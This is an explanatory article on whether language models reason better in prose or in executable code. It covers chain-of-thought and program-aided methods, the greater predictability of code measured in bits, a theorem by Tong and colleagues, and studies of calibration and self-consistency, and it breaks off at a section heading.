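# Natural language versus code as the medium of model reasoning

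## What does it mean for a model to reason in code?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text so far. Given a problem that takes several steps, the model can answer at once or write out some working first. The working can be ordinary prose or a computer program. An interpreter (software that carries out a program's instructions) can run the program and return a result, which it can't do with prose. Many researchers think working in code is more reliable. That claim is hard to judge because switching from prose to code usually changes both the language of the working and the mechanism that turns it into an answer.

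Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, give the two things separate names. A *trace* is the intermediate text that a model writes between reading a problem and giving an answer. An *executor* is whatever turns the trace into an answer: the model itself, a Python interpreter, or a proof checker, which tests whether each line of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones. For a problem x, a trace z and an answer y, the probability of ending up with y is then

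p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over all the traces the model might write. The first factor is the chance that the model writes trace z, and the second is the chance that the executor gets y out of it. If Python is the executor, the second factor is 1 for whatever the program returns and 0 for everything else, so all the uncertainty sits in the writing. If the model is the executor, both factors are uncertain.

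### One problem, worked three ways

How many integers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both? A model working in prose might write this:

> There are 333 multiples of 3 up to 1,000, and 200 multiples of 5. A number divisible by both is a multiple of 15, and there are 66 of those. Each of the 66 appears in both counts and should be in neither, so we subtract 66 twice: 333 + 200 − 2 × 66 = 401.

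This is a *chain of thought*, a trace in natural language from which the model itself draws the answer. Some of the trace is arithmetic notation, but the model still works out the 66 and the 401 without outside tools, using the same process that produces the words.

The model could instead write a short Python program:

```python
count = 0
for n in range(1, 1001):
    if (n % 3 == 0) != (n % 5 == 0):
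        count += 1
print(count)
```

The expression `n % 3` gives the remainder when n is divided by 3, and `!=` ("not equal") makes the condition true when exactly one of the two tests succeeds. Python goes through the thousand numbers and prints 401. A trace written as a program and run by an interpreter is called a *program of thought*. The method has changed along with the notation. The program doesn't use the numbers 333, 200 and 66 or the observation about multiples of 15, because a computer can test a thousand cases in an instant.

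Now suppose that the model writes the same program but has no interpreter. It has to work out in its own text what the program would return, which is called *simulated execution*. It might record that `count` becomes 1 at n = 3, 2 at n = 5, 3 at n = 6, and so on up to 6 at n = 12, and that it stays at 6 at n = 15. Even if the model got each pass through the loop right 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole run to 1,000 right only about 37 percent of the time. A better simulator would notice that the pattern repeats every 15 numbers, with six hits in each block. The 66 full blocks up to 990 give 396, and 993, 995, 996, 999 and 1,000 bring the total to 401, which is correct. However, a model that uses this shortcut is reasoning in prose again, about a program.

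A small slip in the program is instructive too. Suppose the model writes the condition as

```python
    if n % 3 == 0 or n % 5 == 0:
```

and so drops "but not by both". Python's `or` is true when both tests succeed, so the program counts the 66 multiples of 15 once each instead of leaving them out. It runs, produces no error message and prints 467. The interpreter has done its job perfectly. The mistake lies in the *translation step*, the step that turns a problem in words into a program. A model acting as executor at least still has the question in its input, and might catch the missing clause on the way to an answer. Python never receives the question.

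### Why intermediate steps help

Asking for such traces became common after *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The method puts a few worked examples before the question. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the example states that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11 before giving the answer. A large enough model then imitates this form on a new question. The gains were large on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored 17.9 percent when it answered at once and 56.9 percent with a chain of thought.

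In theory, intermediate steps help because a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. An immediate answer has to be computed in one such pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that without intermediate steps, the number of layers limits how many operations can each depend on the one before. With T steps, that number rises to T, and a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a circuit of T simple logic gates can solve. In the paper's experiments, shallow networks that failed at repeated squaring or at composing permutations succeeded once they could write steps. The number of steps has to grow with the problem, however. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that logarithmic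 growth in the number of steps adds little power, while growth proportional to the length of the input adds substantial power on sequential problems.

These results describe what a network could compute, and a trained model may not learn the solution that the theory allows. But studies of trained models are consistent with the theory. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), models use the text they have generated as an external memory, where they look up and update intermediate results. Once "66" is in the trace, the model can use it when generating later tokens without computing it again.

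In ordinary use, reasoning steps seem to help mainly through their content rather than through the extra computation they allow. When Wei and colleagues had their models print a row of dots in place of the steps, or give the reasoning after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no steps at all. Other researchers have since got models to solve hard tasks with nothing but dots, though Wang and Reid (2026) point out in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* that models need dense supervision to learn to do this. Wang and Reid sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired shorter with longer solutions that followed the same plan. For the 13 independently trained reasoning models in the main comparison, the longer solution was half a percentage point *less* accurate on a set of competition mathematics problems, so length made almost no difference. Where longer solutions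 did better, the extra text tended to contain checks, and elaboration alone never distinguished the more accurate solutions from the less accurate ones. None of this favours English over Python, since the lines of a program are tokens too, but with code, something other than the model can execute the trace.

### The program papers of 2022

Two groups tried that option in November 2022. Their scores are outdated because they come from models far weaker than current ones, but their designs still shape the discussion.

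Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) observed that models often broke a problem down correctly but then made arithmetic mistakes. In *PAL* (program-aided language models), the model broke the problem down by writing a program, and Python did the arithmetic. Each example in the prompts paired a question with a program and left out the final answer. They tested the method on 13 mathematical, symbolic and algorithmic tasks, mostly using Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, to write both the prose reasoning and the programs. On GSM8K, Codex scored 19.7 percent when answering directly, 65.6 percent with a chain of thought and 72.0 percent with a program that Python ran.

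The gap was much wider on GSM-Hard, a version of the benchmark in which a random integer of up to seven digits replaces one number in each question. Accuracy fell to 23.1 percent with prose but only to 61.2 percent with programs. In 16 of 25 cases that Gao and colleagues inspected, the prose steps were nearly identical to those for the easy version, so the errors came mostly from calculation. However, they produced most of the new answers by rerunning their own method's programs with the larger numbers, so a faulty program that had reached the right original answer by luck could have put a wrong answer in the key. They checked 25 programs by hand and found no such case.

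They also had Codex write the program and then give the result itself. It scored 23.2 percent, barely better than with no working, and they concluded that the main benefit came from the interpreter. But this was a harsh test of simulated execution, because the sample prompt goes straight from the program to the answer, without the intermediate values that a chain of thought would include. Tong and colleagues have since more carefully separated the effect of writing code from that of running it, and they also attribute the benefit to running it.

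Chen and colleagues tested much the same idea on five sets of mathematical word problems and three of financial questions, and reported an average gain of around 12 percent over chain of thought. With Codex, switching from chain of thought to code raised accuracy on GSM8K from 63.1 to 71.6 percent. On FinQA, which asks about tables and text from company reports, accuracy rose from 40.4 to 64.5 percent, largely because the numbers there run into the millions. Using a calculator to correct the arithmetic in the prose raised GSM8K accuracy only to 65.4 percent. With GPT-4, which they added later, the gap on GSM8K was smaller, with 92.0 percent for chain of thought and 97.2 for code, but on FinQA the scores were still 58.2 and 74.0.

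Some of the less famous results in these two papers complicate the contrast between prose and code. When Chen and colleagues replaced meaningful variable names with a, b and c, GSM8K accuracy dropped from 71.6 to 60.2 percent. Gao and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 71.8 to 59.0, which put programs below their prose baseline of 63.1. Python ignores what variable names mean, so the loss must have occurred when the model wrote the programs, which suggests that a good program of thought relies on the English in it. When Chen and colleagues gave the model no examples, it tended to return to prose by reasoning in the program's comments, and they had to lower the probability of the `#` sign that opens a comment.

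Writing programs also takes some skill. An early text model, text-davinci-001, scored 26.5 percent on GSM8K in prose and 8.6 percent with programs, while its successor scored 46.9 percent in prose and 65.8 percent with programs. Even a capable model makes translation errors like the one in the 467 example. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures on another financial benchmark, TAT-QA. In 47 percent the program had the wrong values in its variables, in 33 percent the logic was wrong, and in 15 percent both were wrong. In the remaining 5 percent they thought the model's answer was right. A program can still run with either kind of mistake.

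### Prose and code together

Leading models can now use both natural language and code on the same problem. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, a page of its developer documentation, Claude runs code for non-trivial mathematics, data analysis and simulation, but answers simple arithmetic and factual questions directly. Its replies interleave commands, their results and ordinary text. With OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a model whose code fails can keep rewriting and rerunning it until it succeeds. Gemini, according to Google's *Code execution*, also uses the results of its runs to work towards a final output. The program that prints 467 would pass through such a loop on the first attempt, because it runs without an error. Anthropic also lets Claude write Python that calls other tools, such as a database query, as functions. In all these systems, the model and the code interpreter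 carry out different steps. Python produces the 401, and the model then reads it and writes the reply to the user.

Reasoning in code happens while a model answers a question, whereas training on code happens earlier, when developers include programs in the text the model learns from. The two are easy to confuse, and *Code to Think, Think to Code* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys both, but a model trained on millions of programs can still answer in plain English. The comparison by Gao and colleagues concerns only reasoning in code, since one code-trained model wrote both the natural-language and the code traces.

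The entropy argument for code is that a programming language offers fewer ways than natural language to express the same step, so the model faces less uncertainty, which entropy measures in bits, about what to write next. The grounding argument is that running a program produces a result that the model did not choose and that can show it to be wrong, which ties the program's symbols to something outside the text. The checking argument is that people and software can test and rerun a program, but not a paragraph. The objection from flexibility is that a great deal of reasoning does not fit into a program. Wei and colleagues noted that a chain of thought is open in principle to any task that people can solve in language, and Chen and colleagues themselves doubted that programs were the best choice for common-sense questions.

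## Is code more predictable than English, and why should that help?

The entropy argument starts from a measurement. When a language model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, the *surprisal* of that token is −log₂ p. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens that might come next, weighted by their probabilities:

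H = −Σ p log₂ p

In the earlier problem of counting the integers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both, a model working in prose might begin with "There", "First", "We" or "Multiples", each with probability 1/4, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. A model writing the program might reach `for n in range(1,` and give probability 0.9 to `1001` and 0.1 to `1000`, for an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. The program is much more predictable at this point, but its small uncertainty matters more because it affects the answer. All four prose openings can lead to the correct answer, 401, but a program with `1000` prints 400 because Python's `range` stops just before its second number and so skips the last integer.

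### Java against English

In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) compared ten Java projects with English text from Project Gutenberg books and the Brown corpus, a balanced collection of texts. They used n-gram models, which estimate the probability of the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens in a training text. They trained each model on 90 percent of a corpus and measured its average surprisal on the rest. This average depends on the model as well as the text, since a better model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. The average for English fell from about 10 bits per token with no context to just under 8 with the longest contexts, and Java's was far lower, in some cases below 2 bits.

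Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* that Java needs around 3 to 4 fewer bits per token than English under n-gram models. They add that this makes code 8 to 16 times more predictable, because each bit is a factor of two (2³ = 8 and 2⁴ = 16). This factor compares the effective number of options for the next token. A text that needs 5 bits per token instead of 8 is eight times more predictable in this sense, but it takes up only 37.5 percent less space when compressed.

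The gap also appears in programming languages other than Java and under models other than n-grams. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu, 2018) compared about 17 million tokens of English with 12 to 19 million tokens of each of five programming languages. The median Java token was about 3 bits more predictable than the median English token under a trigram model, which looks at the two preceding tokens. The difference was 4.3 bits under an LSTM, an older type of neural network that can use longer contexts. Of the five programming languages, Haskell, which is very compact, was closest to English under the trigram model, with a gap of about 2 bits. German and Spanish were within one bit of English under both models.

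*Complexity measurement of natural and artificial languages* (Febres, Jaffé and Gershenson, 2013) found higher entropy in code than in English or Spanish texts of similar length, suggesting that code is less predictable. But its formula uses only the length of a text and the diversity of its words. Code has a large vocabulary because programmers constantly invent new names, and its predictability appears only when a model can use the surrounding text.

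### Grammar or habit?

Some of code's regularity must come from the names and patterns that each team reuses rather than from its grammar. To check whether their result merely reflected Java's simple syntax, Hindle and colleagues trained a model on each of ten Java projects and tested it on the other nine. Every project was more predictable from its own code than from any other project's. All ten share Java's grammar, so grammar can't explain that difference.

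In their 2018 study, Casalnuovo and colleagues stripped out grammar by deleting keywords, operators and punctuation from the code, and function words and punctuation from the English. The remaining text was harder to predict in both cases, but the gap between Java and English widened to about 5.5 bits under the trigram model and 6.6 under the LSTM. *Natural Software Revisited* (Rahman, Palani and Rigby, 2019) reported a similar experiment in which code without its syntax tokens was only slightly more predictable than English. Casalnuovo's group attributes the disagreement to differences in how the two teams removed syntax. If so, the size of the effect depends on what one counts as syntax, and there is no obviously correct choice.

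In another experiment in the 2018 study, the researchers gave the model the parse tree of each English sentence or Java file, which shows how the parts fit together, and measured only how well it predicted the actual words and symbols. The LSTMs had put Java 3.4 to 4 bits below English without the trees, but the gap shrank to under 1 bit with them. For the larger LSTM, 23.4 percent of the Java tokens had an entropy of zero, against just under 5 percent of the English ones. The researchers stress that some of the gap remained, which they take as evidence of choice by programmers. That most of it disappeared seems at least as notable. However, a parse tree also records choices that the writer made, such as whether to use a loop, and the experiment doesn't measure how predictable those are. It therefore can't show how much of the 3-bit reduction is due to grammar alone.

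The 2019 study tested habit more directly. `i = i + 1` and `i = 1 + i` do the same thing, but most programmers strongly prefer the first. Casalnuovo and colleagues took Java code that their language models had not seen and rewrote it without changing what it computed, for example by reordering expressions, adding or removing unnecessary parentheses, and shuffling variable names. They also tried one kind of swap in Python. The models generally gave the rewritten versions lower probabilities than the originals, and human subjects also tended to prefer the versions to which the models had given higher probabilities. Programmers use only a few of the many possible ways to write even a simple loop, and a model trained on their code learns the same habits.

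Some kinds of English are nearly as predictable as code. In the 2018 study, United States federal law was about 4.5 bits more predictable than the Brown corpus under the LSTM, and only 1.1 bits less predictable than Java. Cooking recipes were similar, and NASA directives also fell between the Brown corpus and Java, while Shakespeare and science fiction were about 4 bits less predictable than Java. Rahman and colleagues found that technical discussions in English on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, were about as repetitive as code. A chain of thought about multiples of 15 is more like a recipe than a novel, so the figure of 3 to 4 bits probably overstates the difference in predictability between a prose trace and a code trace.

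### Measurements with newer models

Code is still easier to predict for models far stronger than n-grams. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* scores models on how well they compress various kinds of text, where lower is better. For gemma-4-31B, a Google model from 2026, the Python score is 68 percent of the English Wikipedia score and 75 percent of the score for mathematics papers. The C++ score is 45 percent of the Wikipedia score. In *LLM-based Source Code Compression via Thresholded Symbol Ranking*, Nardone and Ferragina (2026) tested how well 30 language models compress source code, and found that the models' advantage over ordinary compression software was larger on code than on natural language. Ordinary compressors mostly look for exact repeats, so code seems to have many regularities other than exact repeats.

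Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on code, with up to 3.8 billion parameters, and compared their loss (again, average surprisal) with that of models trained on natural language. Loss was generally lower for code across a broad range of model sizes and amounts of data, although the two kinds of model were tested on different text. Luo and colleagues suggest that code has lower *intrinsic* entropy, meaning uncertainty that no model could remove. This is hard to establish from their curves, because one standard formula fitted to the 117 runs implies that the loss on code can never fall below about 0.22, while another that fits slightly better implies no such limit.

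Predictability also varies by programming language. In another paper called *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on seven programming languages and estimated such a floor for each language. C# had the lowest, followed by Java and Rust, and Python had the highest. They attribute this to Python's looser typing and its variety of coding styles. Python is the usual language for programs of thought, so the corpus studies, which focus on Java, probably make the case for code look somewhat better than it is.

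Even a strict notation can be hard for a model to predict. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) compares a model's entropy as it writes the same seven operations in several notations. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average entropy per token was 1.7 times as high in TVM IR, a compiler's internal notation, as in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its chips. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but the model may have seen less TVM IR in training. If so, low entropy partly reflects familiarity, and models are also very familiar with natural language.

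### The next token, the trace and the answer

Lower entropy helps a reasoner only if it makes mistakes rarer. There is some evidence for this within code. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) examines about 8,300 bug fixes from ten Java projects and reports that buggy code tends to have higher entropy. Inspecting the most surprising lines found bugs about as efficiently as using some well-known bug-finding tools. But the study compares buggy code with other code, so it doesn't show that a typical program is more likely to be right than a typical paragraph.

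A given amount of uncertainty can also do more damage in code. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) calls this *token fragility*, because a wrong token often changes what a program does, whereas a reader can usually recover from a wrong word in prose. The paper proposes estimating a model's uncertainty about a program by averaging the entropy of only the few tokens where it is highest. *EARL* (2025) reports that in model-written code for designing computer chips, the syntax is nearly certain and the entropy is concentrated in the tokens that control timing and behaviour. A low average over a whole program may therefore reflect only predictable syntax, such as brackets, even when the model is unsure whether to write `1001` or `1000`.

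The entropy argument also tends to conflate three quantities. Let X be the problem, Z the trace and Y the answer that the executor produces.

**Uncertainty about the next token** is what the studies above measured, averaged over many positions.

**Uncertainty about the whole trace**, written H(Z | X), is the sum of each token's entropy given everything before it, so it depends on length. A 40-token program averaging 0.5 bits per token has 20 bits of entropy, and a 60-token paragraph averaging 1 bit per token has 60. But a 200-token program averaging 0.5 bits per token has 100 bits, more than the paragraph, although its tokens are easier to predict on average. Variation in wording also adds to the sum in the same way as variation in method.

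**Uncertainty about the answer given the trace**, H(Y | X, Z), is what remains once the trace is on the page. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, use it to define how informative a trace is:

I(Y; Z | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z)

They had in mind prose traces that lead to a final program, but the equation applies to any trace and answer. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the answer before one sees the trace, so the difference is how much the trace reduces that uncertainty, which is zero if the trace is irrelevant.

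If Python is the executor, H(Y | X, Z) is zero for any program that doesn't use random numbers or other changing inputs. This is a real change, but it concerns consistency and not correctness. Three invented cases for the counting problem show how far apart these can be:

| What the model does | Entropy of the trace | Entropy of the answer given the trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes correct prose in one of 1,024 equally likely wordings, and always reads off 401 | 10 bits | 0 bits | 100% |
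| Writes the correct program or the faulty one with `or`, with equal probability, and Python runs it | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |
| Always writes the faulty program with `or`, and Python runs it | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0% |

Accuracy falls as the entropy of the trace falls. In the last case, every stage is certain and the answer is always 467. Real models may well behave better than this, but the definitions alone don't guarantee any connection between consistency and correctness, so experiments are needed to measure how often consistent answers are correct.

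A trace also can't reduce uncertainty about the answer by more than its own uncertainty given the problem, so I(Y; Z | X) is never larger than H(Z | X). If the problem fully determines the trace, the trace adds no information in this sense. It can still help by storing intermediate results, but entropy doesn't measure that benefit.

### Prose as code plus noise

Tong and colleagues make the argument without relying on entropy per token. They start from the intuition that the same solution can take more forms in prose than in code. They represent a trace by two kinds of numerical features. The *core*, B, contains whatever determines the answer. In the counting problem, this might be the three counts and the fact that the 66 shared multiples must be subtracted twice. The *wording*, U, contains everything that could change without affecting the answer, such as whether a variable is named `count`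 or `total`.

Prose and code have the same core in this model. The wording of prose is the wording of code plus an extra term:

U_prose = U_code + η

Here η stands for paraphrase, verbosity, the order of remarks and so on. The correct answer depends only on the core, apart from some random error ε:

Y = θB + ε

Tong and colleagues then assume that the wording of code averages zero for any core, that η averages zero for any core and code wording, and that ε averages zero for any core, code wording and η. In other words, someone who knew the core would learn nothing more about the answer from the wording.

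The executor is a linear predictor that computes aB + vU, where a and v are the weights that it puts on the core and the wording. With one feature of each kind, its error is

(aB + vU) − Y = (a − θ)B − ε + vU

The next step is to square this and take the average. The products of vU with the other terms average zero, because of the assumptions, which leaves

average squared error = (error from the core) + v² × (variance of U)

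The error from the core is the same for prose and code. Since η is uncorrelated with the code wording, the variance of prose wording is the variance of code wording plus the variance of η. So the squared error with code minus the squared error with prose is −v² × (variance of η), which can't be positive. Code is therefore never worse than prose for any linear predictor of this kind, which is the theorem. The same reasoning holds with many features, except that a covariance matrix Σ replaces the single variance and the penalty becomes vᵀΣv.

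Suppose the wording has a variance of 1 in code and 4 in prose, and the predictor gives it a weight of 0.2. The penalty is 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 for code and 0.2² × 4 = 0.16 for prose. If the error from the core is 0.50, the total error is 0.54 for code and 0.66 for prose.

### How much the theorem shows

The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that prose adds only noise. The extra prose could instead be correlated with ε, the part of the answer that the core misses, for example if it mentioned a condition that the program left out. The squared error for prose would then have an additional term, −2v times the covariance of η and ε. With a covariance of 0.5 and the same weight of 0.2, this term is −0.20, which lowers the total for prose from 0.66 to 0.46, below the 0.54 for code.

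Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may fail if code omits something relevant or if natural language carries useful signal. In one check that hints at this, they gave Claude Haiku 4.5 either prose it had written directly or prose translated from its code. The model was more accurate with the direct prose in every setting they tried, for example 55.7 versus 50.0 percent. Poor translation could also explain the difference, which was not statistically significant in their main comparison across models.

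Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that code is never worse. A predictor that ignores wording has v = 0, so its penalty is zero for both English and code, and it gains nothing from code. The best predictor in the model ignores wording, because wording contains nothing useful. Code helps only a predictor that mistakenly relies on wording. This fits the experiments of Tong and colleagues, who credit the gain to running the code.

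One might reply that real predictors do make this mistake, because they learn from limited data and pick up accidental patterns. Tong and colleagues suggest something similar, and they support it with a formula for ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear predictor. With p features, n training examples and error variance σ², the expected extra error from having to learn the weights is

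σ² × p / (n − p − 1)

For p = 20, n = 100 and σ² = 1, the extra error is 20/79, or about 0.25. It is the same for prose and code, because both have the same number of features in the model and the comparison assumes the same number of examples. If prose had 20 more features, its extra error would be 40/59, or about 0.68, and code would have a clear advantage. But in this model, η only makes the existing features more variable and doesn't add new ones.

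Greater variability alone does not increase the penalty under least squares. When an irrelevant feature varies more, it is easier to see from the data that it has no effect, so least squares gives it a smaller mistaken weight. If the typical weight on the wording is 0.2 for code, it is 0.1 for prose with four times the variance. The penalty for prose is then 0.1² × 4 = 0.04, the same as 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 for code. The theorem produces a gap between 0.04 and 0.16 only because it holds the weight at 0.2 for both, as if the predictor had not been fitted to the kind of trace it reads.

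In the linear model, a Python interpreter puts zero weight on wording such as variable names. But the language model that writes the program relies on meaningful names, as Gao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found when they removed them. The linear model leaves out this writing stage because it starts from a finished trace with its core intact.

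## Do more uniform traces give more trustworthy answers?

The entropy argument also has a version about groups of traces. If programs vary less than paragraphs, their answers should agree more often, and users could perhaps use that agreement to decide which answers to trust. For example, if a model writes ten different programs for the same question and nine of them print 401, that looks like a good reason to believe 401.

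Whether they can is a question of *calibration*, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 60 percent confidence, about 60 of them are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of all the answers:

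ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers with 50 percent confidence, of which 24 are right. The accuracies are 80 and 60 percent, so both bins are off by 0.10 and the ECE is 0.10. But a low ECE doesn't necessarily make a model useful. A model that is right on 60 percent of questions and always reports 60 percent confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

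One way to measure confidence is to sample several traces for the same question and take the share that reach the most common answer. If seven out of ten traces reach the answer 401, the confidence is 0.7. Using the most common answer as the final one is called *self-consistency*.

This works well if the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose 40 percent of a model's programs for the counting problem print the correct answer, 401, while 20 percent print 467, 20 percent print 400 and 20 percent print 533 (the two counts added, with nothing subtracted). With enough samples, the vote picks 401. Now suppose the other 60 percent all drop "but not by both" and print 467. The vote now picks 467, although each program is as likely to be correct as before and the entropy of the answers has fallen from 1.92 bits to 0.97.

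### Programs against prose in 2023

*Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know* (Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues, 2023) compared the calibration of chain of thought with that of PAL, the program method of Gao and colleagues. The tests used GSM8K, GSM-Hard and three smaller question sets on counting objects, working out dates and repeating words as instructed. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA2 answered each question ten times. All four models are far weaker than current ones.

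Programs were better calibrated in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. These included all ten for the OpenAI models, where ECE fell by about half on average, but only five of the ten for LLaMA2. Three of the OpenAI comparisons show how differently entropy and calibration can be related. (With ten samples, entropy can be at most 3.32 bits.)

| Model and questions | Trace | Entropy of the answers | Accuracy | ECE |
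|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, GSM-Hard | Prose | 2.31 bits | 24.0% | 0.15 |
| | Program | 0.81 bits | 71.3% | 0.07 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, GSM-Hard | Prose | 1.65 bits | 55.2% | 0.13 |
| | Program | 2.43 bits | 62.9% | 0.05 |
| text-davinci-003, object counting | Prose | 0.36 bits | 59.2% | 0.29 |
| | Program | 0.02 bits | 98.0% | 0.02 |

The first comparison fits the entropy argument, since the programs' answers agreed more and were more accurate and better calibrated. The second doesn't fit, because gpt-3.5-turbo's programs disagreed more than its prose answers but were better calibrated. The programs may have disagreed mainly on questions the model got wrong, as they should if agreement is a good signal of confidence, but averages can't show whether they did. In the third comparison, the prose answers were nearly unanimous but wrong two times in five.

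More accurate methods might be easier to calibrate, so Kabra and colleagues fitted a statistical model that controls for accuracy. For the OpenAI models, programs still lowered ECE by about 0.10. For LLaMA2, the estimated effect was 0.01 and far from statistically significant. Each estimate rests on only ten pairs of scores. The comparison also changes both the language of the trace and the executor, so it can't show that the uniformity of code produced the benefit.

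A further experiment varied uniformity more directly, by changing the sampling *temperature*. Lower temperatures make a model choose its most probable tokens more often. At temperatures of 0.7 and 0.5, the larger LLaMA2 model was better calibrated with programs than with prose on all five sets. But going lower made calibration and accuracy worse. On GSM-Hard, reducing the temperature from 0.7 to 0.1 cut the entropy of the programs' answers from 1.72 to 0.54 bits, while ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.38 and accuracy fell from 52.9 to 45.9 percent. ECE has to rise eventually, because if all ten samples always agree, confidence is 1 on every question and ECE equals the error rate.

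### Confidence in newer systems

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence by asking a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to state it. On questions from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model's average confidence in wrong answers was 97 percent without tools, 92 percent when it was prompted to use Python, and 87 percent after reinforcement learning with Python. Web search, by contrast, raised confidence in wrong answers. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the model can tell from a crash or an error message that something has gone wrong, whereas a search nearly always returns something. The Python-trained model was still very overconfident, with an ECE of about 0.69 on AIME.

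A model's token probabilities can also help indicate whether its answer is right. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) took the geometric mean of the probability of the most likely token at each position in a block of Python. Blocks with a high mean tended to follow sounder reasoning, as scored by a separate grading model. When the mean was at least 0.96, their system inserted a sentence telling the model to trust the program's result. Otherwise, it inserted one telling the model to think again. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models.

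Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, had five models translate questions into SMT-LIB, a language for logical constraints, and then used a solver to work out the answers. The entropy of the token probabilities failed to identify the errors. On logic tasks, it worked better to sample several programs for the same question and measure how much their grammatical structure varied. This measure ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one over 93 percent of the time. But no single signal worked best on every task.

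Agreement among a model's answers is a weak guide to correctness on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples, 50 per question. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of samples for 77 percent of the questions, and 48 percent of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini gave less consistent answers and was slightly more accurate. These runs didn't ask for a chain of thought. When gpt-4.1-mini wrote one, its error rate at high agreement fell from 39 to 28 percent. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), a small Llama model's most common answer was right only 28.6 percent of the time on the questions with the highest agreement, less often than on those with the lowest.

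Reasoning in prose can also make errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the weights the same, and measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If four of five wrong samples give 467 and one gives 400, this chance is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. It rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, for instance from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. But reasoning also made errors rarer, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9 to 13.6 percent. A reasoning model's unanimous answer may therefore be more likely to be right than a weaker model's, even though its mistakes are more uniform.

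### Consistency without correctness

One could also try to train a model to write more uniform traces. *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings* (Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can solve a problem again when its numbers change. The same program should work for each version, with only the values of its variables changed. The test set had 1,121 GSM8K problems and 6,701 variants.

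Asking for programs instead of chain of thought narrowed the gap between accuracy on the original problems and on the variants for all six models on GSM8K, and raised accuracy on the variants for five of them. Zhou and colleagues then trained two of the models on Python solutions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of problems it solved in the original but failed in at least one variant fell from 431 to 212. But the accuracy gap hardly changed, from 14.4 to 13.7 points, and the number of problems it got wrong in the original and in every variant rose from 20 to 48. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models learned to fail in the same way each time.

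That description is fair for those 48 problems, but it understates the benefit of the training. Accuracy rose by about five points on both the originals and the variants, so much of the added consistency came from right answers. The trained model also made more mistakes such as answering 4.5 when the question asked for a whole number of books. Rounding such answers on the variants, while leaving the scores on the originals unchanged, reduces the gap from 7.6 to 5.2 points. About 8 percent of the GSM8K variants also have wrong answers in the key, which alone would give a perfect solver a gap of about 8 points, although Zhou and colleagues report that removing them changed the gaps only modestly.

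The limits on transfer are clearer. When the trained Llama model answered in prose, the number of problems with new errors on the variants fell only from 611 to 584. Its accuracy with programs fell slightly on the harder MATH problems. The model seems to have mostly learned a habit of writing programs for one kind of problem.

### Searching over plans

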